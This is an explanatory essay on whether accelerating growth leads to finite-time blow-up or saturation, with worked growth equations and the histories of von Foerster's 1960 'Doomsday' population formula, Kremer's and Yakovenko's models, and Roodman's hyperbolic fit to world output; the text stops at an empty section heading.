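# The technological singularity as a hypothesis: does accelerating change lead to a finite-time blow-up or to saturation?

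## Growth curves that diverge and growth curves that level off

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology changes so fast, or creates intelligence so far beyond the human kind, that human life cannot continue in its familiar form. Mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have worked on the idea since the 1950s. Part of the argument for it is historical. World population and world output, among other things, grew at rising percentage rates for long periods, and some curves fitted to those records reach infinity on a definite date. The usual reply is that nothing on a finite planet becomes infinite, so the growth must eventually level off. Both claims are about the shapes of curves, and basic calculus is very useful for judging them. But the word "singularity" has several meanings, most of which do not involve infinity, so these must be distinguished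 first.

### The senses of "singularity"

Histories of the idea usually begin with the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam does not date the conversation or make it entirely clear which of them used the word "singularity". In recounting it, he mentions neither intelligent machines nor any quantity that goes to infinity.

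The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't establish how fast this feedback loop would run. If each machine took as long to design as the one before and improved on it by the same percentage, capability would grow exponentially. If the improvements shrank quickly enough, capability would level off.

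The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, uses it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which limits prediction because it is "a point where our models must be discarded". He noted that von Neumann, by contrast, seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, and added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained the word with two analogies. In mathematics a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and in physics it is a place where the rules change. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces the metaphor to black holes rather than mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge listing the mathematical analogy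 first.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings of the term in the literature. One places the singularity at the inflection point of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops speeding up, which is nearly the opposite of a divergence. Only the ninth, infinite progress in a finite time, requires anything to become infinite, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also complains that the name has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. The complaint is fair, because an argument against infinity does not refute Good's feedback loop or Vinge's limit of prediction. Equally, a curve that diverges in a particular year is not by itself evidence that superhuman intelligence will arrive then.

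The mathematical sense of "singularity" is the relevant one for fitted growth curves. A finite-time singularity, or blow-up, occurs when a modelled quantity goes to infinity at a finite time, called the critical time, t_c.

### Three growth equations

Let x be the size of something that grows, t the time in years, and dx/dt the amount by which x rises per year. The simplest law makes growth proportional to size:

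dx/dt = kx, with the solution x(t) = x₀e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting level and k is the constant percentage growth rate. The doubling time is also constant, so at 2% a year x doubles every 34.7 years, whatever its value. An exponential eventually passes every finite level, but it is finite on any given date.

Hyperbolic growth results when the percentage rate itself rises as a power of the level reached:

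dx/dt = kx^(1+d), with d greater than 0

x(t) = x₀(1 − t/t_c)^(−1/d), where t_c = 1/(k·d·x₀^d)

The percentage growth rate is now kx^d, so x grows proportionally faster as it gets larger. As t approaches t_c, the bracket shrinks to zero and x grows without bound. Economists and AI researchers often write the exponent 1 + d as a single number r, called the returns exponent. x blows up in finite time when r is above 1, grows exponentially when r is exactly 1, and grows more slowly than exponentially when r is below 1. When r is one half, x rises roughly as the square of time.

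Take x₀ = 1, k = 0.02 and d = 1, so that dx/dt = 0.02x². The formula gives t_c = 50, and the solution simplifies to x = 50/(50 − t). Growth starts at 2% a year, and the first doubling takes 25 years. The growth rate doubles whenever x does, so the second doubling takes 12.5 years and the third 6.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, because 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 and so on adds up to 50. An exponential that also starts at 1 but keeps growing at 2% a year reaches only 2.7 by year 50.

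Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out two properties of the equation that matter when using it to predict a date. Any positive d, however small, produces a blow-up, and t_c depends on the starting level, so the growth law alone does not determine the date. If the example starts at x = 2, the divergence comes after 25 years instead of 50. The date is also very sensitive to d. With k = 0.02 and x₀ = 1, lowering d from 1 to 0.1 moves the critical time from year 50 to year 500, and d = 0.01 moves it to year 5,000. All three curves diverge in finite time, but only the first does so soon enough to matter for planning.

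The logistic equation adds a ceiling K to the exponential:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K), with the solution x(t) = K/(1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−kt))

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. Absolute growth per year peaks at the inflection point, x = K/2, and then declines as x approaches K. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the equation to describe populations that exhaust their resources. Sandberg applies it to knowledge. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, K is that number, and each discovery makes the remaining ones harder to find.

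A logistic ceiling can rise. People raise the carrying capacity of their land through farming and medicine, for example. Johansen and Sornette let the carrying capacity K increase as a power of the population p, steep enough to keep K well ahead of p. The limiting term then drops out, and the logistic equation becomes the hyperbolic one. Even when a limit exists at a given moment, the outcome therefore depends on whether growth raises that limit faster than it uses up the room below it, and for how long.

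### A hyperbola with a ceiling

The same braking term works on a hyperbola. Put a fixed ceiling of K = 1,000 on the worked example:

dx/dt = 0.02x²(1 − x/1,000)

This curve cannot blow up, because growth stops at 1,000, but for most of its course it is hard to distinguish from a curve that does blow up. Each curve starts at 1 in year 0, and the table gives the year in which it reaches a given level.

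| Level x | 2% exponential | Hyperbola | Hyperbola with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 25.00 | 25.03 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 37.50 | 37.57 |
| 8 | 104.0 | 43.75 | 43.85 |
| 100 | 230.3 | 49.50 | 49.74 |
| 500 | 310.7 | 49.90 | 50.25 |
| 900 | 340.1 | 49.94 | 50.40 |
| 1,000 | 345.4 | 49.95 | never |

The capped curve reaches 100, a hundredfold rise, less than three months after the pure hyperbola does. In year 50, when the hyperbola becomes infinite, the capped curve is at about 184, less than a fifth of its ceiling, and is still speeding up. It then climbs from 500 to 900 in about eight weeks and flattens out. Someone who had fitted a hyperbola to the first 45 years would have predicted, to within a few months, when the old pattern of growth would break down, but would have wrongly expected the curve to reach infinity.

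That accuracy depends on how high the ceiling is. If K is 10 instead of 1,000, the curve doesn't reach 90% of its ceiling until about year 66, and an observer in year 50 would see no abrupt change.

Blow-up and saturation can therefore each correctly describe a different part of the same curve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes this point about artificial intelligence and doubts that anyone in that field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Proponents claim that a hyperbola may fit a substantial part of the rise better than an equally simple exponential. Ord adds that a hyperbola will probably fail at an earlier date than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level. In the table, the hyperbola does fail early, around year 50, but by then it has covered a range of levels that the exponential needs more than two centuries to cover.

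Some economists apply a stricter test. Sandberg quotes a paper on growth theory in which an account of knowledge counts as plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and never falls to zero at a finite date in the past. In the equation dx/dt = kx^r, any r above 1 violates the first condition and any r below 1 violates the second, so only exponential growth (r = 1) satisfies both. Sandberg objects that this unnecessarily requires an abstract model to hold for all time, past and future. The objection seems right, because by the same standard the first 45 years of the capped curve would not count as hyperbolic growth, although a hyperbola fits them to within about 2%.

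The argument also counts against the other side. If a model only has to hold for a limited period, its success during that period is weak evidence about what happens afterward. For example, the first 45 years of the capped curve contain almost no information about whether K is a thousand or a million.

### A test for blow-up

Power laws are only one family of growth laws. For the general case, write dx/dt = f(x), where f(x) is the speed of growth at level x. The time needed to climb a small step dx is dx/f(x), the distance divided by the speed. Adding up the steps from the starting level to infinity gives

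t_c = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, its value is the time at which x reaches infinity. If it is infinite, x stays finite at all times. For this test, Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, requires f to be positive at every level from x₀ upwards and smooth enough that each starting point leads to only one future. The test is named after the mathematician Osgood, and *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) also credits it to him.

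For f(x) = kx, the integral of 1/f(x) is ln(x)/k, which grows without limit, so exponential growth never blows up in finite time. For f(x) = kx², the integral from x₀ to infinity is 1/(k·x₀), which is the time until blow-up. With k = 0.02 and x₀ = 1, that is 50 years, as before.

When f(x) = kx·log x, the percentage growth rate, k·log x, rises for ever, so growth is super-exponential and eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(x·log x) is log(log x), which grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the curve has no critical time. Starting from x = 2 with k = 0.02 and natural logarithms, the first doubling takes 34.7 years, the second 20.3 and the third 14.4. The doubling times keep shrinking, much as they do for the hyperbola, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. Ord shows that x grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is itself an exponential.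 The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation partly because it avoids the divergence.

Shrinking doubling times therefore don't prove that a blow-up is approaching. In Ord's simpler example, growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on never reaches infinity. But a change as small as replacing log x with its square makes the integral converge, so the curve does blow up in finite time.

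A more serious difficulty is that the integral runs to infinity. Whether it converges depends entirely on how f behaves at levels far above any observed so far, because every finite range adds only a finite amount of time. Ord concludes that, for AI, measurements over a limited range can neither establish nor exclude a blow-up without a strong assumption about the form of the growth law. The same reasoning applies to population or output. A researcher who fits dx/dt = kx^r and reports a critical time has assumed that the power law continues forever, and the date depends on that assumption as much as on the data.

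The test also covers only a single quantity that grows continuously at a rate that depends on its present size. Growth in discrete steps would make a blow-up harder, while feedback between several quantities allows blow-ups in more cases. Johansen and Sornette couple population to capital and technology and get blow-ups that none of the three would produce alone. Ichida studies equations in which growth depends on a slowly fading memory of past levels. In one of them, the quantity blows up but would not grow at all without the memory.

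### Growth rate against level

One way to tell these curves apart in data is to plot the percentage growth rate, which is the yearly increase divided by the level, against the level. An exponential gives a flat line. The hyperbola with d = 1 gives a straight line rising from zero, and other positive values of d give rising curves. A logistic gives a straight line that falls from k to zero at the ceiling.

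*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses the equation dx/dt = kx(1 + x/B), where B is a constant level. It differs from the logistic equation only in the sign before x/B, so a plot of relative growth rate against x slopes upwards instead of downwards. Growth is approximately exponential while x is far below B, and becomes hyperbolic, heading for a finite-time blow-up, when x is far above B. Growth can therefore look exponential for a long time before it diverges. It can also look hyperbolic for a long time before it levels off.

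Yakovenko prefers to plot 1/x against time, a habit from physics. For d = 1, the points fall on a straight line that reaches zero at t_c, and any bend away from zero is easy to see. In the worked example, 1/x drops by 0.02 every year, from 1 to zero in year 50. The method suits only d = 1, whereas plotting growth rate against level requires no guess at d or t_c.

*Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) also uses growth rates to compare exponentials with finite-time singularities. The growth rate of atmospheric carbon dioxide was most likely still rising in 2009, which is consistent with a curve that diverges. The paper takes this as a sign of a coming change of regime, since nobody expects the amount of carbon dioxide to become infinite.

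A growth rate that rises in a nearly straight line as x increases does not prove that x will blow up in finite time. The equation with x·log x never blows up, yet its growth rate also rises with x. Its line bends over gently, but noise in real records can easily hide the bend. The hyperbola with a ceiling of 1,000 also gives an almost straight line at first. At x = 100 its growth rate is 180% a year, compared with 200% for the pure hyperbola. The rate peaks at 500% when x reaches 500, then falls to zero at the ceiling. Absolute growth keeps increasing until x is about 667, so in this example the percentage rate turns down three weeks before the curve of x itself begins to slacken.

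## World population: the 1960 equation that diverged in November 2026

The best-known blow-up date calculated from real data is for world population, and it can be checked against more than sixty years of later counts. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it diverged on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois who worked on cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. Their formula stayed fairly close to the real population for three decades and then went badly wrong.

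### The fitted formula

The paper starts from births minus deaths per person per year, which it calls productivity. Biologists often assume that productivity falls as a population becomes more crowded, as in the logistic equation, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and his students thought that people might be different because they communicate. Creatures that cannot communicate compete with each other for food and space. People can form coalitions, and a large enough coalition is, in the language of game theory, a single player whose only opponent is nature. More people could then mean better protection against hunger and disease, so that productivity rises with the population N:

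(dN/dt)/N = aN^d, with the solution N(t) = C/(t_c − t)^(1/d)

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with a and C as constants. The paper offers little direct evidence for the coalition argument beyond general remarks about cities and mass communication, so the argument depends on how well the curve fits.

To fit it, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from one another. The method of least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, gave

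N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The stated errors were ±5.5 years on the date, about 8% on the constant and 0.009 on the exponent. An exponent this close to 1 means the percentage growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The 0.87 in the date corresponds to mid-November, and Yakovenko explains the exact day as a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

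The authors claimed that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards, for fun. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, which is not unreasonable, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The power law therefore cannot hold for all of the past.

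The error of 5.5 years also greatly understates the uncertainty, because it assumes the formula is correct and covers only the scatter of the data. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a critical time around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is raised to 1.17. Johansen and Sornette used data up to 2000 and a more elaborate curve, and put the date at 2052, give or take ten years.

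### The letters and the "peoplo-stat"

Mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper in letters to *Science*, the journal that had published it. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes the words "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" from those letters. One objection, reported in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), was that a population cannot double in less time than a baby takes to develop. That is true, but it does little to undermine most of the forecast. A doubling on this curve takes about half the time left before t_c, so it takes less than nine months only from May 2025. The crowding also becomes physically impossible only very late, since the formula gives one person per square metre of land about eleven hours before t_c. The critics had shown that the curve must fail before it diverges,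 which nobody seriously disputed, but not that it would be wrong about 1980 or 2000.

The Week quotes Harold Dorn, writing in *Science* in 1962, as expecting the prediction to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". It took about thirty years for the prediction to prove unreliable.

The authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern's historical account based on von Foerster's papers, found that von Foerster wrote the replies alone, although all three authors signed them. He sent *Science* a withering answer to one letter, but had to revise it when he learned at the last moment that its writer had been joking. Readers also had trouble telling how seriously to take the original paper. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional: population approaches infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the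 last two millenia". According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, *Time* magazine reported soon afterwards that von Foerster did not believe in the infinity and wanted to dramatise where any fast-multiplying population must end up.

The paper does seriously propose controlling population growth. Followers of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who held that population always presses against the food supply, expected famine to stop the growth. Von Foerster and his students replied that technology had kept up through several revolutions in two thousand years and would probably do so for another three generations. Our descendants would not starve, they wrote; "They will be squeezed to death." Since hunger would not stop the growth in time, people would have to do it deliberately, with a population thermostat, or "peoplo-stat". Because nobody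 wanted shorter lives, it had to work by halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. Von Foerster and his students cared less about the target population than about finding some way to hold it constant.

They did not say how. The paper mentions legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children as suggestions already in circulation. MacEachern finds nothing in von Foerster's writings, published or unpublished, that favours coercion. In a letter to a Canadian woman who had written to him about unwanted pregnancies, von Foerster agreed wholeheartedly that women should be free to decide how many children to have.

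### More people, more ideas, more people

The coalition argument is vague about what a larger population does better. The economist Michael Kremer argued more specifically in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993) that a larger population produces more ideas. An invention takes about the same effort however many people use it, so a population with twice as many potential inventors should improve its technology about twice as fast.

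Kremer's simplest model has three parts. Output Y depends on the level of technology A and on the population p, working a fixed amount of land:

Y = Ap^α, with α between 0 and 1

Because α is below 1, each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before, and income per person, Ap^(α−1), falls as population rises. The second part comes from Malthus. Whenever income per person is above a subsistence level ȳ, population grows until income is back at ȳ. Setting Ap^(α−1) equal to ȳ gives the population that a given technology can support:

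p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, for example, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people, and nobody is any richer. The third part is the assumption about ideas, with g as a constant:

(dA/dt)/A = gp

Since p rises by 1/(1−α) per cent for every 1% rise in A, the growth rate of population is

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1−α)

which is the hyperbola with d = 1. Von Foerster's fitted exponent implies a d of 1.01. Kremer thus derived from a few economic assumptions almost exactly the equation that the earlier paper had found by fitting a curve.

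He then regressed the growth rate of world population on its level, using estimates that go back a million years. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Von Foerster's constant is equivalent to 0.56 points per billion. The agreement is good, but the million-year span makes it look stronger than it is. World population was still below 0.6 billion in 1700, so nearly nine-tenths of the range of population in the data comes from the period since then, and the fitted line mostly describes that period. The ancient figures are also rough reconstructions.

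Kremer's comparison of isolated regions is more original and does not depend on the modern period. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, the rising sea cut off the Americas from Eurasia and Africa, and Tasmania from Australia. If these regions started with similar technology, the larger ones had more people, so they should have produced more ideas and become more densely populated. By about 1500, shortly after Columbus restored contact, the Old World had almost 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people used simpler tools. On the small Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the population had died out. This ranking matches the model's prediction, but there are only five regions, and they differ in climate, crops and domesticable animals as well as in size, so the comparison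 supports the mechanism without proving it.

*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), which cites Kremer, takes the same approach. It starts in year 1 and stops in 1973 because the growth rate had already begun to fall by then.

### Two errors that cancelled

World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, three years after the paper appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. But IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, whose website collects the debate, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*.

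The formula's growth rate explains how this was possible. It equals 0.99 divided by the years remaining until November 2026, which gives only 1.6% for 1963. Real growth in the 1960s was well above that, so population ran ahead of the curve. Real growth later slowed, but it did not drop below the formula's rising rate until the mid-1970s. Population then took almost twenty more years to fall back to the curve. The table compares mid-year values of the formula with United Nations estimates.

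| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual relative to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% above |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 12% below |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 38% below |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 94% below |

The close match around 1990 is thus partly luck. The formula had underestimated growth and was now overestimating it, and for a few years the two errors cancelled. SciTechDaily dates the point where the formula overtook the actual population to about 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has the actual population still ahead in 1994, but the gap in those years was around 1%, less than the difference between sets of population estimates.

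Plotting population against time therefore reveals the break about thirty years late. Plotting growth rate against population shows it far sooner, because the growth rate stops rising at a little over three billion people. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (Popular Science, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Cohen added that nobody at the time knew that growth was at its all-time peak. That seems fair to von Foerster and his colleagues, but it is less reassuring about their method, since even a perfect fit to everything known in 1960 would have given no warning of the break.

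Population growth has slowed through a process called the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, especially among children, while families stay large, so population grows quickly. Later the birth rate falls too, and growth slows. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, says in the Tiroler Tageszeitung that the formula fits extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. He attributes the rapid growth of recent centuries mainly to falling mortality. Once few children die, further falls in child mortality can add little to growth. Surveys almost everywhere now find that people want about two children, which Ediev describes as a population thermostat missing from von Foerster's model. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, close to what von Foerster and his co-authors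 had called for, though most of the world did not need government control of births to reach it.

The United Nations' 2024 revision of its projections, as IBTimes UK summarises it, has population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then declining slightly. That forecast also depends on assumptions about births. The economist Javier Birchenall wrote about von Foerster's formula in *Science* in autumn 2026, weeks before the critical time, for which a "Doomsday Conference" had been announced in Vienna. According to the Tiroler Tageszeitung, he argues that the mathematics was not wrong, but that von Foerster and his co-authors had turned a passing demographic phase into a timeless law. Birchenall thinks that people who now fear depopulation make the same mistake in the other direction. As a parody, he extends Japan's current natural decrease of 0.77% a year to the whole world and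 finds the planet empty on 5 May 3108. (A steady 0.77% decrease would still leave almost two million people alive then, so the reported date needs some further assumption.) He applies the same warning to artificial intelligence, where present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

Birchenall is right that a fitted curve is not a law, but that does not fully answer someone who proposes a mechanism as well as a curve. Ediev concedes that the good fit may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge. If so, we need to know which part of the feedback stopped working.

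### A second hyperbola from 1700

Yakovenko studied world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits the whole period. Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, and population took some 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. Growth then gradually became faster than exponential, following a curve that would have diverged in 3130. Around 1700 it abruptly became about four times as fast, and the data from then until 2000 follow a new curve that would diverge in 2030.

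This counts against the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. On Yakovenko's reading, someone with perfect records up to 1700 would have dated the divergence eleven centuries too late, because nothing in the first curve indicated that a second would follow.

His explanation of the curves resembles Kremer's. He calls the accumulated knowledge, technology and infrastructure of civilisation F, and makes the growth rate of population proportional to F and the growth rate of F proportional to population:

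(dN/dt)/N = F/C_F and (dF/dt)/F = N/C

Here C_F and C are constants. It follows that F/C_F − N/C never changes. If we call this difference 1/T, the population growth rate is 1/T + N/C, which is his equation from earlier. Growth is exponential at first and hyperbolic later. These equations include no Malthusian subsistence level, so the hyperbola doesn't depend on that assumption of Kremer's.

But C fell to about a quarter of its old value around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000, by about 18 parts per million for each additional billion people. This correlation fits his account, but it would also appear if more people burned more fuel. Either way, the strength of the feedback changed once by a large factor, for reasons outside the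 equations, and it could change again.

Yakovenko also tries to predict what replaces the infinity. He borrows a device from quantum physics that bends a curve away from zero just before it gets there, and applies it to 1/N. In simplified form the result is

N = C/√((t_c − t)² + τ²)

with τ = 32 years. Far from t_c this is the old hyperbola. Near t_c it turns into a rounded peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline that mirrors the rise, down to 5.8 billion in 2062. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a curve that levels off instead, but Yakovenko rejects it because it requires the yearly increase, and not population itself, to peak at t_c.

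Yakovenko's curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well, but its forecast already looks doubtful. Popular Science gives the present population as around 8.3 billion, which is above the predicted maximum four years before the predicted peak. This excess is weak evidence by itself, because Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than those of the United Nations. The growth rate is stronger evidence, since his curve implies growth of about 0.3% in 2026 and the real rate is still around 0.8%. After the peak, the world population would have to shrink by an average of 1.1% a year for three decades, faster than Japan's natural decrease today. This decline follows from the symmetry of the function he chose, not from any data on births or ages. Yakovenko has good evidence that hyperbolic growth ended, but much less evidence about what population will do next.

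### Whether falling births cut the loop

The best-known account of the failure is *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander that is also available on the Slate Star Codex Podcast (2019). Alexander calls it very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He accepts Kremer's loop, in which more people have more ideas, better technology supports more people, and growth speeds up each time around. He argues that around 1960, people in richer societies began to have fewer children. Technology kept improving but no longer led to more people, so population growth stopped accelerating, and so did growth in the supply of ideas.

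The timing supports him, since the growth rate peaked in 1963, and so does the way growth slowed. In the logistic model, crowding and scarcity stop growth, but from the 1960s on there was enough food for the growing population, and birth rates fell furthest where people were richest. Kremer had already allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which higher income raises population growth in poor societies and lowers it in rich ones. Population fell below its hyperbolic path without having reached a limit set by land or food.

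The argument overstates how much depended on the fall in births. If the birth rate had stayed at its 1960 level of about 35 per thousand people a year and medicine had abolished death, population would have grown by 3.5% a year, a rate that von Foerster's formula passes in 1998. Even a birth rate of 50 per thousand, close to the highest that whole countries have recorded, would have postponed the break only until 2007. Ediev likewise says that the biological limits of fertility would have ended hyperbolic growth anyway. The fall in births therefore explains only why the acceleration ended as early as the 1960s, because a feedback loop that depends on human reproduction has a maximum speed and would have reached it eventually.

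Kremer's version of the loop had also begun to fail long before 1960. It assumes that income per person stays at subsistence, with all gains from technology going into population growth. But incomes in the industrial countries had been rising since the nineteenth century, so a growing share of the gains was going into higher living standards.

Slower population growth need not slow the supply of ideas at the same rate. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population as long as the share of people doing research keeps rising, although that share cannot exceed 100%. Alexander suggests that if machines could do the research, wealth could buy more of it directly, without population growth.

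## World output since 10,000 BCE

Population stopped growing hyperbolically in the 1960s, but the world economy did not have to slow down with it, because output per person can also grow. Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, while population rose by only a quarter. GWP since 10,000 BCE can be read as a hyperbola, like von Foerster's curve for population, or as a few periods of exponential growth with fast transitions between them. Some critics think the early figures are too weak to support either reading.

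### A hyperbola with random shocks

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted the hyperbola with unusual statistical care in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people each living on $400 a year in 1990 dollars, a subsistence income. This puts GWP at $1.6 billion, rising to $73.6 trillion by 2019.

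Fitting a curve to output against time treats every departure from the curve as a passing error. But if growth depends on the size of the economy, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its growth for a long time afterwards. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), puts such shocks into the growth equation itself:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

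Y is GWP. The term sY^(1+B) is the hyperbolic growth law, with B in place of d, and δY is a steady gain or loss in proportion to output. The last term adds a random shock, dW, at every instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the square root mainly for convenience, because it makes X = Y^(−B) follow an equation that financial economists already use for interest rates. He can therefore calculate the odds of different outcomes exactly. Output becomes infinite when X reaches zero.

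Chance strongly affects when output blows up in this model. In one of Roodman's simulated histories, it does so by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not done so by 5000 CE.

He chose the parameters that made each observation most probable, given the one before it. His preferred fit uses roughly one figure per decade after 1950 and gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The percentage growth rate therefore rises by a little under half each time output doubles. The median blow-up date, projected from 2019, is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Within the model, the chance that output never blows up is about one in 10^69, but this figure means little outside it.

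The date is fairly stable under changes to the ancient data. When Roodman scaled the early figures up or down by their estimated uncertainty, the median moved only to 2043 or 2050. Using annual data after 1950, or adding three guesses that go back to a million BCE, gave medians between 2041 and 2073. The same equation does much worse when fitted to income per person, where its median simulated history blows up before 6000 BCE.

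Roodman also argues that ordinary growth theory leads naturally to this kind of equation. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, because it creates a second copy of the economy. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so doubling technology too doubles output again, to 4. If the economy reinvests that output on the same terms, each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the next round it rises 49-fold.

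Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Roodman thinks this assumption is hard to defend over thousands of years. But income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, which Roodman's equation does not explain. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both the earlier acceleration and the later steady growth by the demographic transition. Once extra output no longer led to extra people, the remaining feedback through capital and technology was too weak to keep growth accelerating.

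### The shortfall since 1990

Roodman refitted the equation at each date using only earlier observations, to test how well it would have predicted new data. GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions. The last four observations, from 1990 onwards, were all low relative to the predictions.

The size of the misses is easier to see in growth rates. The table compares actual growth in Roodman's series with the rate his preferred equation gives for the level of output at the start of each period.

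| Period | Actual growth (% a year) | Equation (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| 1970–1990 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 1990–2010 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

World output followed the same pattern as population. The industrial economy ran far ahead of the hyperbola for more than two centuries, then stopped accelerating, and the hyperbola caught up. By 2019 the equation implied growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth was 2.9%. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth in 2024 at a little over 3%, while the equation implies about 8%.

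Roodman's median blow-up date is therefore 2031 with data through 2000, but 2047 with data through 2019. Even without refitting the equation, each further year of 3% growth brings the modelled blow-up only about half a year closer.

Roodman takes the infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the human economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast. He thinks the economy could surge, most plausibly through artificial intelligence, or collapse. In one simulation, production uses up natural resources and the explosion turns into a crash. He also says the recent steady growth may be a pause of a century or so. That is possible, and earlier slowdowns did end. But if a century of slow growth counts as a pause, it will take a very long time for any data to count against the hyperbola.

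### Hunting, farming and industry

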